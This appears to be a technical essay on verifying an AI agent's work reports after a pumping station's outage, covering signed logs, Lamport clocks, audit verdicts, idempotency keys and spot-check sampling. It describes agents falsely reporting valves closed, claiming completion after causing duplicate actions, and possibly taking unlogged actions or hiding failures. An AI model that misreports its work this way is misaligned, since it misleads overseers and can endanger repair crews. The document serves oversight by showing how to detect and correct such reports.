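While disconnected, Salas's agents may only propose actions, so the center can reject outdated work before it takes effect. This would suit the station's two inspection reports and any order the agent hasn't started. It can't help with a valve that the agent closed at 11:30 under an order the office had canceled at 11:00. For that order, the office needs to record separately that the report is true and that the work was no longer wanted.

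The office authenticates the site computer by sending it a random number to sign. A valid signature shows that the computer has the right key now and isn't replaying an old answer. The computer also sends the versions of its model and software, preferably as measured by a secure chip when the computer started.

If this check fails, an impostor may have taken the station's place, a technician may have replaced the computer, or the office may have changed its keys during the outage. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, the book that describes the shop's inventory agent, Goujon (2026) gives each generation of keys a higher number than the last. Components reject anything signed under a withdrawn generation, although an old key still verifies signatures for a while after a routine change. If the outage outlasted that overlap, a strict check would reject an honest station's whole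 log. The office should therefore keep old public keys for checking entries from the outage, unless it withdrew a key because someone had stolen it.

If the agent's log fails authentication, the office can set it aside and continue with the second writers' records, which have their own keys.

### Gaps, rollbacks and resets

Starting from the fingerprint it received just before 10:00, the office requests every later entry and recalculates the chain. Damage and tampering usually leave different traces. A faulty storage card tends to break the chain at a few entries, whereas someone who rewrites the log and recalculates the chain produces one that is valid throughout but doesn't contain the office's fingerprint.

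Someone could also restore an old copy of the site computer's entire storage. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains how a counter in protected hardware exposes this. The software raises the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new value with that state. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the hardware counter, and the stored value is lower if the state is an old copy.

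An ordinary crash can produce the same mismatch. If the power fails after the software raises the counter but before it saves the state, the stored value is one too low, and the software can't distinguish this from an attack. A difference of 50 would need 50 such crashes, so the office should treat it as a rollback unless the power records show an extraordinary number of failures.

The choice of hardware matters on a device that may run for years. According to *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protecting stored data, the counters in common security chips are slow and wear out early. The paper favors the counter in a protected area of eMMC storage, the flash memory built into many small computers, because it is faster and lasts much longer.

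A gap in the sequence numbers reveals entries missing from the middle of the log, but not from the end. *CoVault* (2022), a system for analyzing personal data, handles this by warning the user whenever numbers requested in a query should exist but don't. The office can do the same only if it knows how far the numbering should go. Suppose the log ends at entry 2,650, but the valve gateway stored a fingerprint for entry 2,710 during a regular exchange. Then at least 60 entries are missing. The site computer may have run out of storage, or someone may have deleted them.

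### Collecting and matching the other records

The office should fetch records directly from the gateway, valve controllers, position sensors and camera, using each device's own keys, so that the records don't pass through the agent's software. If a station has only one modem, a separate encrypted connection to each device still prevents changes to the records in transit, but whoever controls the modem can block all the connections.

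If the office can't reach a device, it has learned nothing about the agent. It should keep open any reports that depend on that device's record, and not count them as false.

The office has to match records in both directions. For each completion report, it looks for the command and its effect in the other records, which can expose work the agent claimed but didn't do. For each command in the controllers' records, it looks for a matching entry in the agent's log, which can expose actions the agent didn't report. Each outside record should support only one report, so that one valve movement can't serve as evidence for two orders.

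An action with no matching log entry was not necessarily taken by the agent. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. At the station, a technician at the control panel could equally have caused an extra valve movement.

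Retries complicate matching because one order can produce two commands. Salas gives each intended effect a permanent identifier. When a device resends a request with the same identifier, the center returns its earlier decision and does not act again. In each version of a test on one computer, Salas deliberately dropped one acknowledgment, and the retry produced no duplicate. A station could use the order number as the identifier, provided the gateway does not rerun finished orders.

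### What to send first over a narrow link

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) sets out the steps a charging station follows when it reconnects after being offline. The station uploads completed charging sessions first because customers' bills depend on them, then incident logs, then compressed sensor data. It then downloads new settings and any model updates, reconciles its list of authorized users, and synchronizes its clock last. The sequence has no step for verifying the log. The paper's tests took place in controlled conditions, not at working charging stations.

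A pumping station needs to send the data that lets the office reach verdicts soonest. The table assumes a link of 9,600 bits per second with no overhead. The log and photograph sizes come from the earlier estimates, and the other sizes are illustrative.

| What the station sends, in order | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Latest fingerprint, hardware counter and clock readings | 1 KB | 1 second |
| The claimed state of each of the 20 orders | 2 KB | 2 seconds |
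| Controller, gateway and sensor entries for the 18 valves | 12 KB | 10 seconds |
| The agent's entries for orders where the records disagree | 40 KB | 33 seconds |
| One inspection photograph | 2 MB | 28 minutes |
| The rest of the agent's log | 2.5 MB | 35 minutes |

The office would have the main evidence on all the valves within a minute and wait about an hour for the rest. If the second writers' records are good, it can judge the valve reports without the agent's full log, but it needs that log to check the chain and investigate causes.

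If the link is likely to fail again, the office could use a text classifier to choose which reports to examine first, but a classifier's score is not a basis for deciding whether a report is true.

The charging paper reasonably leaves clock synchronization until last, since correcting the clock earlier would hide how wrong it had been. But the station should send its clock reading at the start, so the office can note the difference.

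### Ordering events without trusted clocks

Sequence numbers show the order of one component's entries, but not the order of entries from different components. Suppose the agent's log shows that it sent a close command at 10:40, while the valve controller's log shows the motor running at 10:38. Either the motor ran before the command, or one of the clocks is wrong.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without relying on clocks. Event *a* *happened before* event *b* in three cases:

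- both took place in the same component, and *a* came first
- *a* was the sending of a message, and *b* was its receipt
- a series of such steps leads from *a* to *b*

If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them *concurrent*. The definition depends only on what could have influenced what.

A *Lamport clock* is a counter that follows this order. Each component raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. A component that receives a message sets its own counter above the value in the message. For the close command, this might give:

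1. The agent's runtime sends the command as event 6.
2. The controller, whose last event was number 2, receives it and logs the receipt as event 7.
3. The controller runs the motor as event 8.
4. It sends a reply as event 9.
5. The runtime, still at 6, receives the reply and logs it as event 10.

The counter values show that the command came before the motor ran, whatever the two clocks read. If event *a* happened before event *b*, then C(*a*) < C(*b*), where C is the counter value.

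An event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen first. Suppose the station's camera, which exchanged no messages with either component, numbered a photograph of the valve as its event 4. That number is lower than the command's, but the camera may have taken the photograph after the command. Lamport's method can still put all events in a single order, with an arbitrary rule for ties, which is useful for software that has to process them in the same sequence everywhere. An investigator can't treat that order as evidence of what came first. If the gateway had triggered the camera with a message containing the gateway's counter value, the investigator could tell that the photograph came after that message.

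One device can also affect another through the water, without sending a message. When a valve closes, the flow meter downstream registers a drop, but its counter may be lower than the valve's because it received no message from the valve. Lamport warned that a system's order of events can differ from the order its users perceive, and proposed synchronized physical clocks as the remedy. The station therefore still needs reasonably accurate clocks on its sensors.

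*AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, uses a Lamport-style clock for all its evidence and physical time only for timeouts. After a restart, an agent sets its counter to at least the highest value in its own ledger so that it doesn't reuse old numbers. If someone had deleted the end of the ledger before the restart, the counter would resume too low and the agent could reuse numbers from the deleted entries. Two different entries with the same number would be a sign of the deletion.

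### Merging offline records in the AAM/5C model

Goujon's AAM/5C model, a reference design for companies that let agents run their information systems, uses Lamport clocks to reconcile changes made offline. While an agent is cut off from its central database, it assigns a counter value to each change it makes to its local copy. When the agent reconnects, the system merges the changes in counter order.

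A compromised agent could raise its counter to give its own changes priority. Goujon therefore requires two checks before a merge: the agent's signature must be valid for the current generation of keys, and the agent must not be in quarantine. Goujon acknowledges that these checks stop only an agent already detected as compromised. If either check fails, or if two changes tie, the reference source always overrides the local copy.

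That rule suits a shop whose central database is the authority on stock. It would work badly for a valve, because the central display at 16:00 still shows the position from 10:00. If a signature failed and the merge kept the old value, the office would see "open" for a valve that had been closed for hours. The station should use the valve's sensor as the reference for its position. The checks also don't catch false completion reports. An agent in good standing can sign "valve 7 closed" while the valve is open, so the merge has to wait for the verdicts.

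The model's design target is for all copies to agree within five minutes of reconnection. Goujon states that no figure in the book comes from measurement.

*MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the knowledge of several agents, shows one way to test such a target. In each trial, run over a real long-distance network, the researchers cut an edge node's connection, changed the status of a claim on two machines that were still connected, and restored the link. They then recorded whether the edge node caught up and how long it took. This measures how soon the copies agree, but not whether they are correct.

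### What to settle before anyone reads the records

Suppose the office reads the records first and then decides what "complete" should mean. It could pick a definition that makes the agent look good or bad. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues adapt the conditions for accepting an assurance engagement, in which a practitioner tests a statement against set criteria. A claim about an agent is *auditable* only if it specifies four things in advance:

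- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Their example is a company's statement that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The auditable version is narrower and covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses in March, under version 3 of a named policy.

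For the pumping station, the office could specify before the outage that the claims cover version 2 of the 20 orders, from 10:00 to 16:00. A valve order would be complete if the valve's controller received the command for that order and the position sensor then read the target position. An inspection would be complete if the camera stored an image of the right part and a person at the office agreed with the agent's finding. The controllers, sensors and camera would write the records, and the office would read them directly.

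Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts for a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation, *supported* if they show that every action was recorded and complied, and *undecidable* otherwise. An undecidable verdict must identify the missing record.

The absence of something required, such as an approval, counts as a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete for the period. Otherwise, someone may have given the approval even though the record doesn't show it.

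By this definition, one false report would contradict the claim that the agent completed all 20 orders. A single verdict on all 20 is too coarse for an office that has to decide what to do about each valve, so the office should judge each report separately.

### Why a valid log can't show that it is complete

Zhao and colleagues base their argument on two possible histories of the outage. In one, the agent sends 18 valve commands, all permitted. In the other, it sends the same 18 and also opens a bypass valve without permission, but leaves that command out of its log, so the log is the same in both histories.

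The claim that every command the agent sent was permitted is true only in the first history. A checker who reads only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that isn't wrong in either, because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the log can't distinguish the two histories, because they depend only on the log's entries, which are identical in both. They would all verify even with the bypass valve still open. A stronger hash function would not help, because the log contains nothing about the missing command. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its design goals because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

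Salas found the same limit in working software. In one test, a central service carried out 18 approved actions, while agents with direct access to the target system took another eight without approval. The service's ledger stayed consistent but recorded none of these eight. A separate program that compared the ledger with the target system's journal found all eight within about 130 milliseconds. It raised no false alarms in a control run without unapproved actions. Everything ran on one computer, and Salas had arranged for the journal to be complete.

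Approvals need an outside record for the same reason. If the agent's log shows that the office approved draining a tank, the log would look the same if the agent had made up the approval. The office can easily check the entry against its own record of what it approved.

A single reliable record of a violation can contradict a claim that none occurred, even if most other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires records that would have shown any violation. Zhao and colleagues prove only that such records are necessary. The records may not be sufficient, for instance if the agent can bypass the gateway that writes them.

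### Where the assumptions fail at a site

The proofs depend on three assumptions: the agent may leave out actions but never invents them, independent writers are accurate and outside the agent's control, and a complete record contains every event of its kind. Any of these assumptions could fail at a pumping station.

The office can't assume that the agent never logs invented actions, because false completion reports often describe work that never happened. Without that assumption, the log is weaker evidence. If the agent logged valve 7 as "closed", the valve may have closed or it may have stayed open. The log would be the same in both cases, so it can't confirm the report on its own. It also can't prove a violation on its own, as it can in the proofs, where the assumption holds. The office needs an outside record before it accepts either conclusion.

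Records can be inaccurate because sensors can fail. If each of the 18 position readings had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong reading would be 17%. Applied strictly, the argument about two histories would make every report undecidable, because there is always a possible history in which the sensors failed. "Supported" therefore has to mean supported on the assumption that named records are accurate.

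The office can test that assumption. A technician can move a valve by hand and watch whether the reading changes. Software can flag a sensor whose reading hasn't changed for a month even though the controller has run the motor several times. If a flow meter covers the same pipe, the office can compare its readings with the sensor's, and it should decide in advance how to handle a disagreement. A sensible rule would be to mark the report undecidable and send someone to look.

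A controller's log is incomplete if the controller loses power or overwrites old entries. The log's sequence numbers and power-on entries can reveal some of these gaps. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but they suggest planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often a checker reaches the right verdict. A station could do this during a planned disconnection by sending one harmless command and omitting it from the agent's log.

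### The verdicts on the 20 work orders

If the controllers' log and the position sensor records are complete and accurate, commands for 17 of the 18 valve orders arrived, and 16 valves reached their targets. The camera has an image for one of the two inspections.

| Report | Controller log | Sensor or camera | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 valve orders | Command received | Valve reached its target | Supported |
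| Close valve 4 | Command received and motor run | "Open" throughout | Contradicted |
| Close valve 7 | No command received | "Open" throughout | Contradicted |
| Inspect pump 1 | Not relevant | Image shows an intact casing | Supported |
| Inspect pump 2 | Not relevant | No image | Undecidable |

The records support 17 of the completion claims, contradict two and are not enough to decide one. Matching the commands back to the orders finds no extra commands, because each of the 17 belongs to one order.

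The agent reported valves 4 and 7 closed, but valve 4 is probably stuck, and valve 7's controller had no power. These faults need different repairs, and only the controllers' log shows which valve has which fault.

The verdict on pump 1 also depends on the image being good enough for the inspection. A sharp photograph of the casing can show a visible crack but not a leak on the far side, so if the order covered the whole casing, this report would be undecidable too.

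The report on pump 2 can't be confirmed or refuted because the missing image has several possible explanations. The agent may never have inspected the pump, it may have looked at live video without saving a frame, or the camera may have deleted the image to free space. If the order had required a saved image and the camera's stored images were known to be complete, the missing image would contradict the report.

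The next table shows how the totals change when a record is lost or loses its independence.

| Change to the records | Supported | Contradicted | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Controllers' log lost | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Controllers' log lost, but the claim covers only the valves' positions | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Position log lost | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| The agent's administrator also runs the controllers, and an insurer asks | 1 | 2 | 17 |

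Without the controllers' log, the sensors still show 16 valves at their targets, but a technician rather than the agent could have moved them. The office can accept those 16 reports if it only needs to know where the water is going. To decide whether to trust the agent with more work, it also needs the gateway's own record of the commands, if the gateway kept one. The sensor readings alone are enough to refute the two contradicted reports.

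Shared administration has the same effect on an outsider. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as a single party. If that team can also edit the controllers' log, an insurer should give that log no more weight than the agent's own log. The water company's managers may reasonably accept it, because they want to know whether the agent lied, and the agent has no key to that log. The table assumes that someone else runs the sensors and the camera. If the same team ran those too, the insurer couldn't treat any report as supported. It should also be careful with contradicted reports, because an employee who left a valve open might alter a record to blame the agent.

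### Who should bear the burden of an undecidable report

Zhao and colleagues ask who should bear the uncertainty when the record doesn't show what happened, and leave the answer to their readers. But they insist that a missing record isn't proof of a violation. In their company email case, a storage migration destroyed an hour of approval records. They report the loss as a record-keeping failure and classify the affected email as undecidable.

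The verdict on pump 2 should stay undecidable for the same reason, but the office should treat the order as unfinished. If undecidable reports counted as complete, anyone able to delete records could get a report accepted by deleting the record that contradicted it.

Treating an order as unfinished doesn't always mean repeating the work. Repeating an inspection is harmless and takes only a few minutes of camera time, but someone should test the water before repeating a dose of chlorine.

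Blame is harder to assign. Whoever can most easily prevent the loss of a record should usually bear the consequences when it is lost. If a supplier runs both the agent and the camera, the water company could refuse to pay for an inspection with no image. This would be unfair if the image disappeared in a power cut that the supplier couldn't have prevented. A contract could exempt losses that an independent record explains, such as those caused by a power failure shown in the controllers' log.

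The office should count undecidable reports as neither true nor false and give the agent's rate of false reports as a range. With complete records, two or three of the 20 reports are false, or 10% to 15%. If the controllers' log is lost, the range for the same outage is 10% to 95%.

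## Correcting false reports and setting the rate of spot checks

The records contradict the agent's reports that it closed valves 4 and 7, but they don't show whether its report on pump 2 is true. Changing the central display from "closed" to "open" is not enough, because people, software and the agent may already have acted on the false reports.

### Finding the work that relied on a false report

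Suppose order 9 was to open a drain below valve 4 and empty the pipe for a repair. The agent opened the drain at 13:10 because its log wrongly showed valve 4 closed. Its report on order 9 is true, but water has been running through valve 4 and out of the drain for almost three hours. If the office followed up only the contradicted reports, it would leave the drain open.

If the log lists the inputs behind each action, the office can trace the damage from a false entry by finding the actions that used it, then the actions that relied on those, and so on until it finds no more. Without this list, the office has to suspect every later action on the same pipe. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record leads to a limited set of effects to correct. Only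 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer a way to roll anything back.

The office should stop any ongoing harm before it redoes any work, so it closes the drain first and then sends someone to free valve 4. Valve 7 needs more care because its controller had no power and the agent's close command may still be in the queue. If a technician restores power without clearing the queue, the valve could move while someone is working on it.

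Some of the dependent work can stay as it is. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have led the shop to reorder stock and add the customer to a mailing list, and whether the shop reverses either depends on its policy. Similarly, if the agent slowed a pump because it believed valve 4 was closed, the office could keep the lower speed as long as the pressure is acceptable.

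### Notifying people and appending the correction

A repair crew that wrongly believes valve 4 has isolated a pipe could be in danger, so the office should call the crew first. It should then tell whoever schedules the pumps, any customers whose supply changed, and the regulator if the rules require it. Each message should include the original claim, the current facts, how long the error lasted and what the recipient should do. To reach everyone, the office needs a list of the people and programs that received the original report.

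The office then adds a correction to the log and leaves the original entry in place. The correction gives the original entry's number and fingerprint, the verdict, the evidence, the time and the name of the person who decided. For valve 4, the evidence is that the motor ran but the position sensor read "open" throughout.

The office corrects a false report by appending a new entry and leaving the original in place. Deleting the original would break the hash chain, destroy the evidence of what the office believed when it made later decisions, and make the agent look more reliable than it was. Programs that read the log must therefore check for corrections, or they will keep relying on the false "closed" status. If a correction turns out to be wrong, the office appends another.

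### What to do with an undecidable report

The office can inspect the result, repeat the task if that is safe, or accept the uncertainty and name someone responsible for it. For pump 2, it can repeat the inspection. If the order had been to flush a pipe for five minutes at noon, an inspection at 16:00 might not show whether the flush happened, and repeating it would waste water. A manager could accept that report as unresolved and record a reason and a date for reviewing the decision, but the order should still not count as complete.

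In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can choose between such options. Their software could look for evidence, wait, retry, continue with other tasks, undo a step or hand the task to an authorized person. Two models running locally reached certified completion in 30 of 58 cases when a planner recommended each next step, and in 9 of 58 when they received only the evidence.

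However, a station may not need a planner. In a separate test without language models, planning and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. The researchers also gave the software a full list of possible outcomes, which a real station would not have, but some tasks still stayed unresolved.

### Task identifiers that make repetition safe

Permanent identifiers, like those in Salas's test, make it safer to repeat a command, as long as the receiving device stores the identifiers it has already accepted. Engineers call such an identifier an *idempotency key*.

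Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Li deliberately disrupted commands and kept a hidden record of what each service had done. The test covered 25,930 runs, and most of the instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once.

When a service carried out a command but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they first checked whether it had been done. When the command was still on its way during that check, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a command twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs.

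Valve 7's queue could cause the late-command problem. If an agent reads "open" and sends a second command before the controller regains power, two commands may be waiting when it does. Repeating a valve closure is harmless, but repeating a chemical dose is not. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent such duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking produced exactly one action in 84% of runs. Automatically attaching a key to every command did so in 94% of runs, with far less waiting.

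Across the main types of fault, offering keys on every command cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Ordinary software at the station should therefore attach the order number as the key. The office also can't rely on agents to mention duplicates, because they reported the task complete in 90% of the runs in which they caused one.

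Keys prevent repeated actions only if the receiving system checks them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) sent keys to 12 simulated workflows, only three of which used them to block repeats. Duplicates disappeared in those three, but across all 12 the share of runs with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%. A valve controller would also need to store the keys it has received so that they survive a power cut.

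Software underneath the agent can cause duplicates too. In 2024, Jepsen, which tests databases under faults, found that the jetcd library was automatically resubmitting transactions and making some completed ones look failed. In Li's tests, automatic retries hidden from the model cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%.

Preventing a duplicate also doesn't establish whether the first attempt worked. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software just after an action took effect. Idempotency keys alone prevented duplicates, but the software could not determine the outcome in any of 100 cases. When it also checked the target system afterward, it determined the outcome in all 100. The target was a small database that recorded every action. A pumping station would need sensors or controllers that keep an equally good record.

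### Compensating actions and what they can't undo

When an action has gone wrong, the office may be able to offset it with another. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed this for long database transactions. A *saga* divides a long transaction into smaller ones. The system guarantees that either all of them succeed or *compensating transactions* run to repair the partial result. For example, if an agent has closed one supply line but can't open its replacement, the compensating action is to reopen the first.

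Compensating commands must run in the right order. If the agent closed valve 3 and then opened a drain below it, reopening valve 3 before closing the drain would send water straight down the drain. *SagaLLM* (2025), a design for applying sagas to agents, tracks the dependencies between steps so that it can compensate for them in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes that design for letting a language model choose the compensating action and its inputs, which the model may invent. At a station, engineers should decide before an outage which command compensates for which. The reply to a compensating command can also be lost, so the office has to verify that command like any other.

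Physical work exposes the limits of both methods.

| Action | What a task identifier can do | What a compensating action can do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a dose of chlorine | Stop the dosing pump from repeating the dose | Dilute what is still in the tank, but not recall water that people have drunk |
| Opening a door | Stop a late copy of the command from opening it again | Lock the door, but not undo an entry |
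| Releasing water | Stop a second release | Close the gate and refill the tank, but not reverse a flood |

An identifier also doesn't prevent a technician from repeating the dose by hand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. The station could use the same classes to sort actions for its offline limits.

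### How many reports to inspect

Even a supported report can be false if a sensor is wrong, so the office should also send people to inspect a sample of the work. Ten outages like this one would produce 200 reports. Suppose that 4 are false and the office inspects 50 at random. It misses all four only if every one of them is among the 150 reports it leaves out. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

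1 − (150 × 149 × 148 × 147) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 69%

On average, the office would find one of the four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to inspect 105 reports.

A sample with no false reports also puts an upper bound on the agent's long-run share of false reports, *p*. The chance that 100 random inspections find none is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the 95% upper bound is about 3%. The table gives the same calculation for smaller samples.

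| Random inspections | Chance of finding at least one of 4 false reports in 200 | Upper bound on the false share if none turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 26% |
| 20 | 35% | 14% |
| 50 | 69% | 6% |
| 100 | 94% | 3% |

These figures assume that an inspection always exposes a false report, which may not be true if someone has moved the valve since the report. The upper bounds also assume that false reports occur independently. If one broken tool can make a dozen reports false in the same outage, 100 inspections from ten outages give much weaker evidence about the next outage than the table suggests.

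### Favoring severe consequences and missing records

Simple random sampling gives a report about a bypass valve the same chance of being checked as one about a chlorine dose. The office can reduce the likely harm by inspecting more of the reports where an error would be serious or where no second writer recorded the work.

Suppose 20 of the 200 reports are in this high-risk group, and the office inspects all 20 plus 30 of the other 180 at random. It will find any false report in the high-risk group, but if all four false reports are among the routine ones, its chance of finding at least one falls from 69% to 52%. That tradeoff is reasonable if errors in routine work are easy to fix.

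The share of false reports in such a sample no longer estimates the overall share. Suppose the inspectors find three false reports in the high-risk group and one among the 30 routine reports, for a total of 4 out of 50, or 8%. Each routine inspection stands for six reports, so the better estimate is 3 + 6 = 9 false reports out of 200, or 4.5%. This estimate is rough because a single routine finding accounts for two-thirds of it.

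To make this correction, the office must record each report's chance of selection. Staff can find errors by inspecting reports on a hunch or because a classifier flagged them, but those reports should stay out of the estimate. The office should also keep some random checks of routine work to find errors it didn't expect.

### Rehearsing an outage before deployment

Before relying on these measures, the operator can stage an outage and see how the agent and the office respond. The station's logic controllers should stay on, and the test should use valves that are safe to move. The table lists some faults to introduce and the results to look for.

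| What the test team does | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Cuts the agent's connection to a valve just after the valve closes but before the reply | The agent checks the position or reports the outcome as unknown |
| Makes a tool return an error | The agent reports the order as failed |
| Makes a tool return "ok" although the valve can't move | The agent claims no more than "acknowledged" |
| Plants a false report of a closed valve | The office marks it contradicted |
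| Removes the only record that could settle a report | The office marks it undecidable and names the missing record |
| Fills the log's storage | The gateway refuses new commands, except any needed to reach a safe state |
| Changes nothing | The office marks the report supported |

The team keeps a sealed list of the planted faults, hidden from the people judging the reports. Afterward, the team counts correct verdicts and false alarms and measures how long after reconnection the correction takes to reach everyone affected. It then appends entries that identify the planted reports, so nobody mistakes them for real ones. If the office catches all 30 planted false reports, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90%.

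In recent tests of agents, Sah and colleagues ran every task both with and without a fault. Two small models that would fit on a site computer succeeded in 84% of the runs without a fault. When a reply got lost, they recovered in only 47% of the tasks they could otherwise do. A rehearsal without paired runs could not distinguish an agent that recovers badly from one that can't do the work.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) includes faults that change a number by 20% to 60% without raising an error. At the station, such a fault would be a pressure gauge that reads 4 bar instead of 3. The paper excludes runs in which the fault never occurred. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a repeatable schedule of faults, which would let an operator compare two versions of an agent under the same conditions.

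The rehearsal should run with all safeguards on, because they can change the agent's behavior. Li added software that told the model it would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help less often, and its duplicates from late commands rose from 50% to 71%.

Cutting the network isn't enough either. *NATS 2.12.1* (Kingsbury, 2025) illustrates this with a test of JetStream, the part of the messaging software NATS that stores copies of messages on several computers. Test programs sent uniquely numbered messages while the test cut network links, paused and crashed programs, damaged files and simulated power failures. The test then repaired the faults and looked for every message that JetStream had acknowledged.

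Simple network partitions, pauses and program crashes caused no losses in that version. In one run, simulated power failures lost 131,418 of 930,005 acknowledged messages. By default, JetStream acknowledged messages immediately but flushed them to disk only every two minutes. In another run, file damage on a minority of the computers lost about half of the acknowledged messages.

A station's log could have the same weakness: an entry could appear saved before a power failure but be missing after the restart. Synadia, the company behind NATS, has since documented the risk and notes that operators can make JetStream force every write to disk. This is slower but commonly recommended for single-server installations, and the delay would cause little trouble at the pumping station, which logs one entry every 17 seconds. To check that saved entries survive a power failure, the rehearsal should cut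 the site computer's power as well as its link.

### Changing the limits without rewarding concealment

The office should adjust the agent's offline limits to fit the cause of each false report it finds. Valve 4 needs a repair, and the agent should not be allowed to report a valve closed while its sensor reads "open". The tool for valve 7 should return "queued" when it has only queued a command. Until someone fixes these faults, the office could bar the agent from starting work that depends on either valve. Cutting the cap on all 20 orders would slow the station without fixing either fault.

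Raising a limit should require more evidence than lowering one. After 100 clean random inspections, the agent could still make false reports 3% of the time. At that rate, it would make up to 0.6 false reports per outage on average with a cap of 20 valve commands, and up to 1.2 with a cap of 40. A good record on bypass valves also doesn't justify allowing more commands on the main supply line.

If every admitted failure lowers the agent's score or the supplier's payment, falsely reporting success becomes more attractive. Suppose the office relies on random inspections alone and checks 50 of every 200 reports, so a false report has a 25% chance of discovery. To deter false reports, the penalty for one would then have to be more than four times the penalty for an admitted failure.

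The agent may not respond to a penalty at all, since it won't remember one unless somebody puts it into its instructions or training. The supplier will respond to a penalty, and it chooses the model and writes the instructions. Training can also cause false reports directly, as OpenAI believes it did with o3.

A better rule is to treat an honest report of failure as a request for repair and not penalize it. The office should still inspect a few of these reports, in case the agent is giving up on work it could do. It should also compare the number of reported failures with the number of faults in the valve controllers' logs. If the agent reports fewer failures while the controllers record as many faults as before, it is probably hiding failures.
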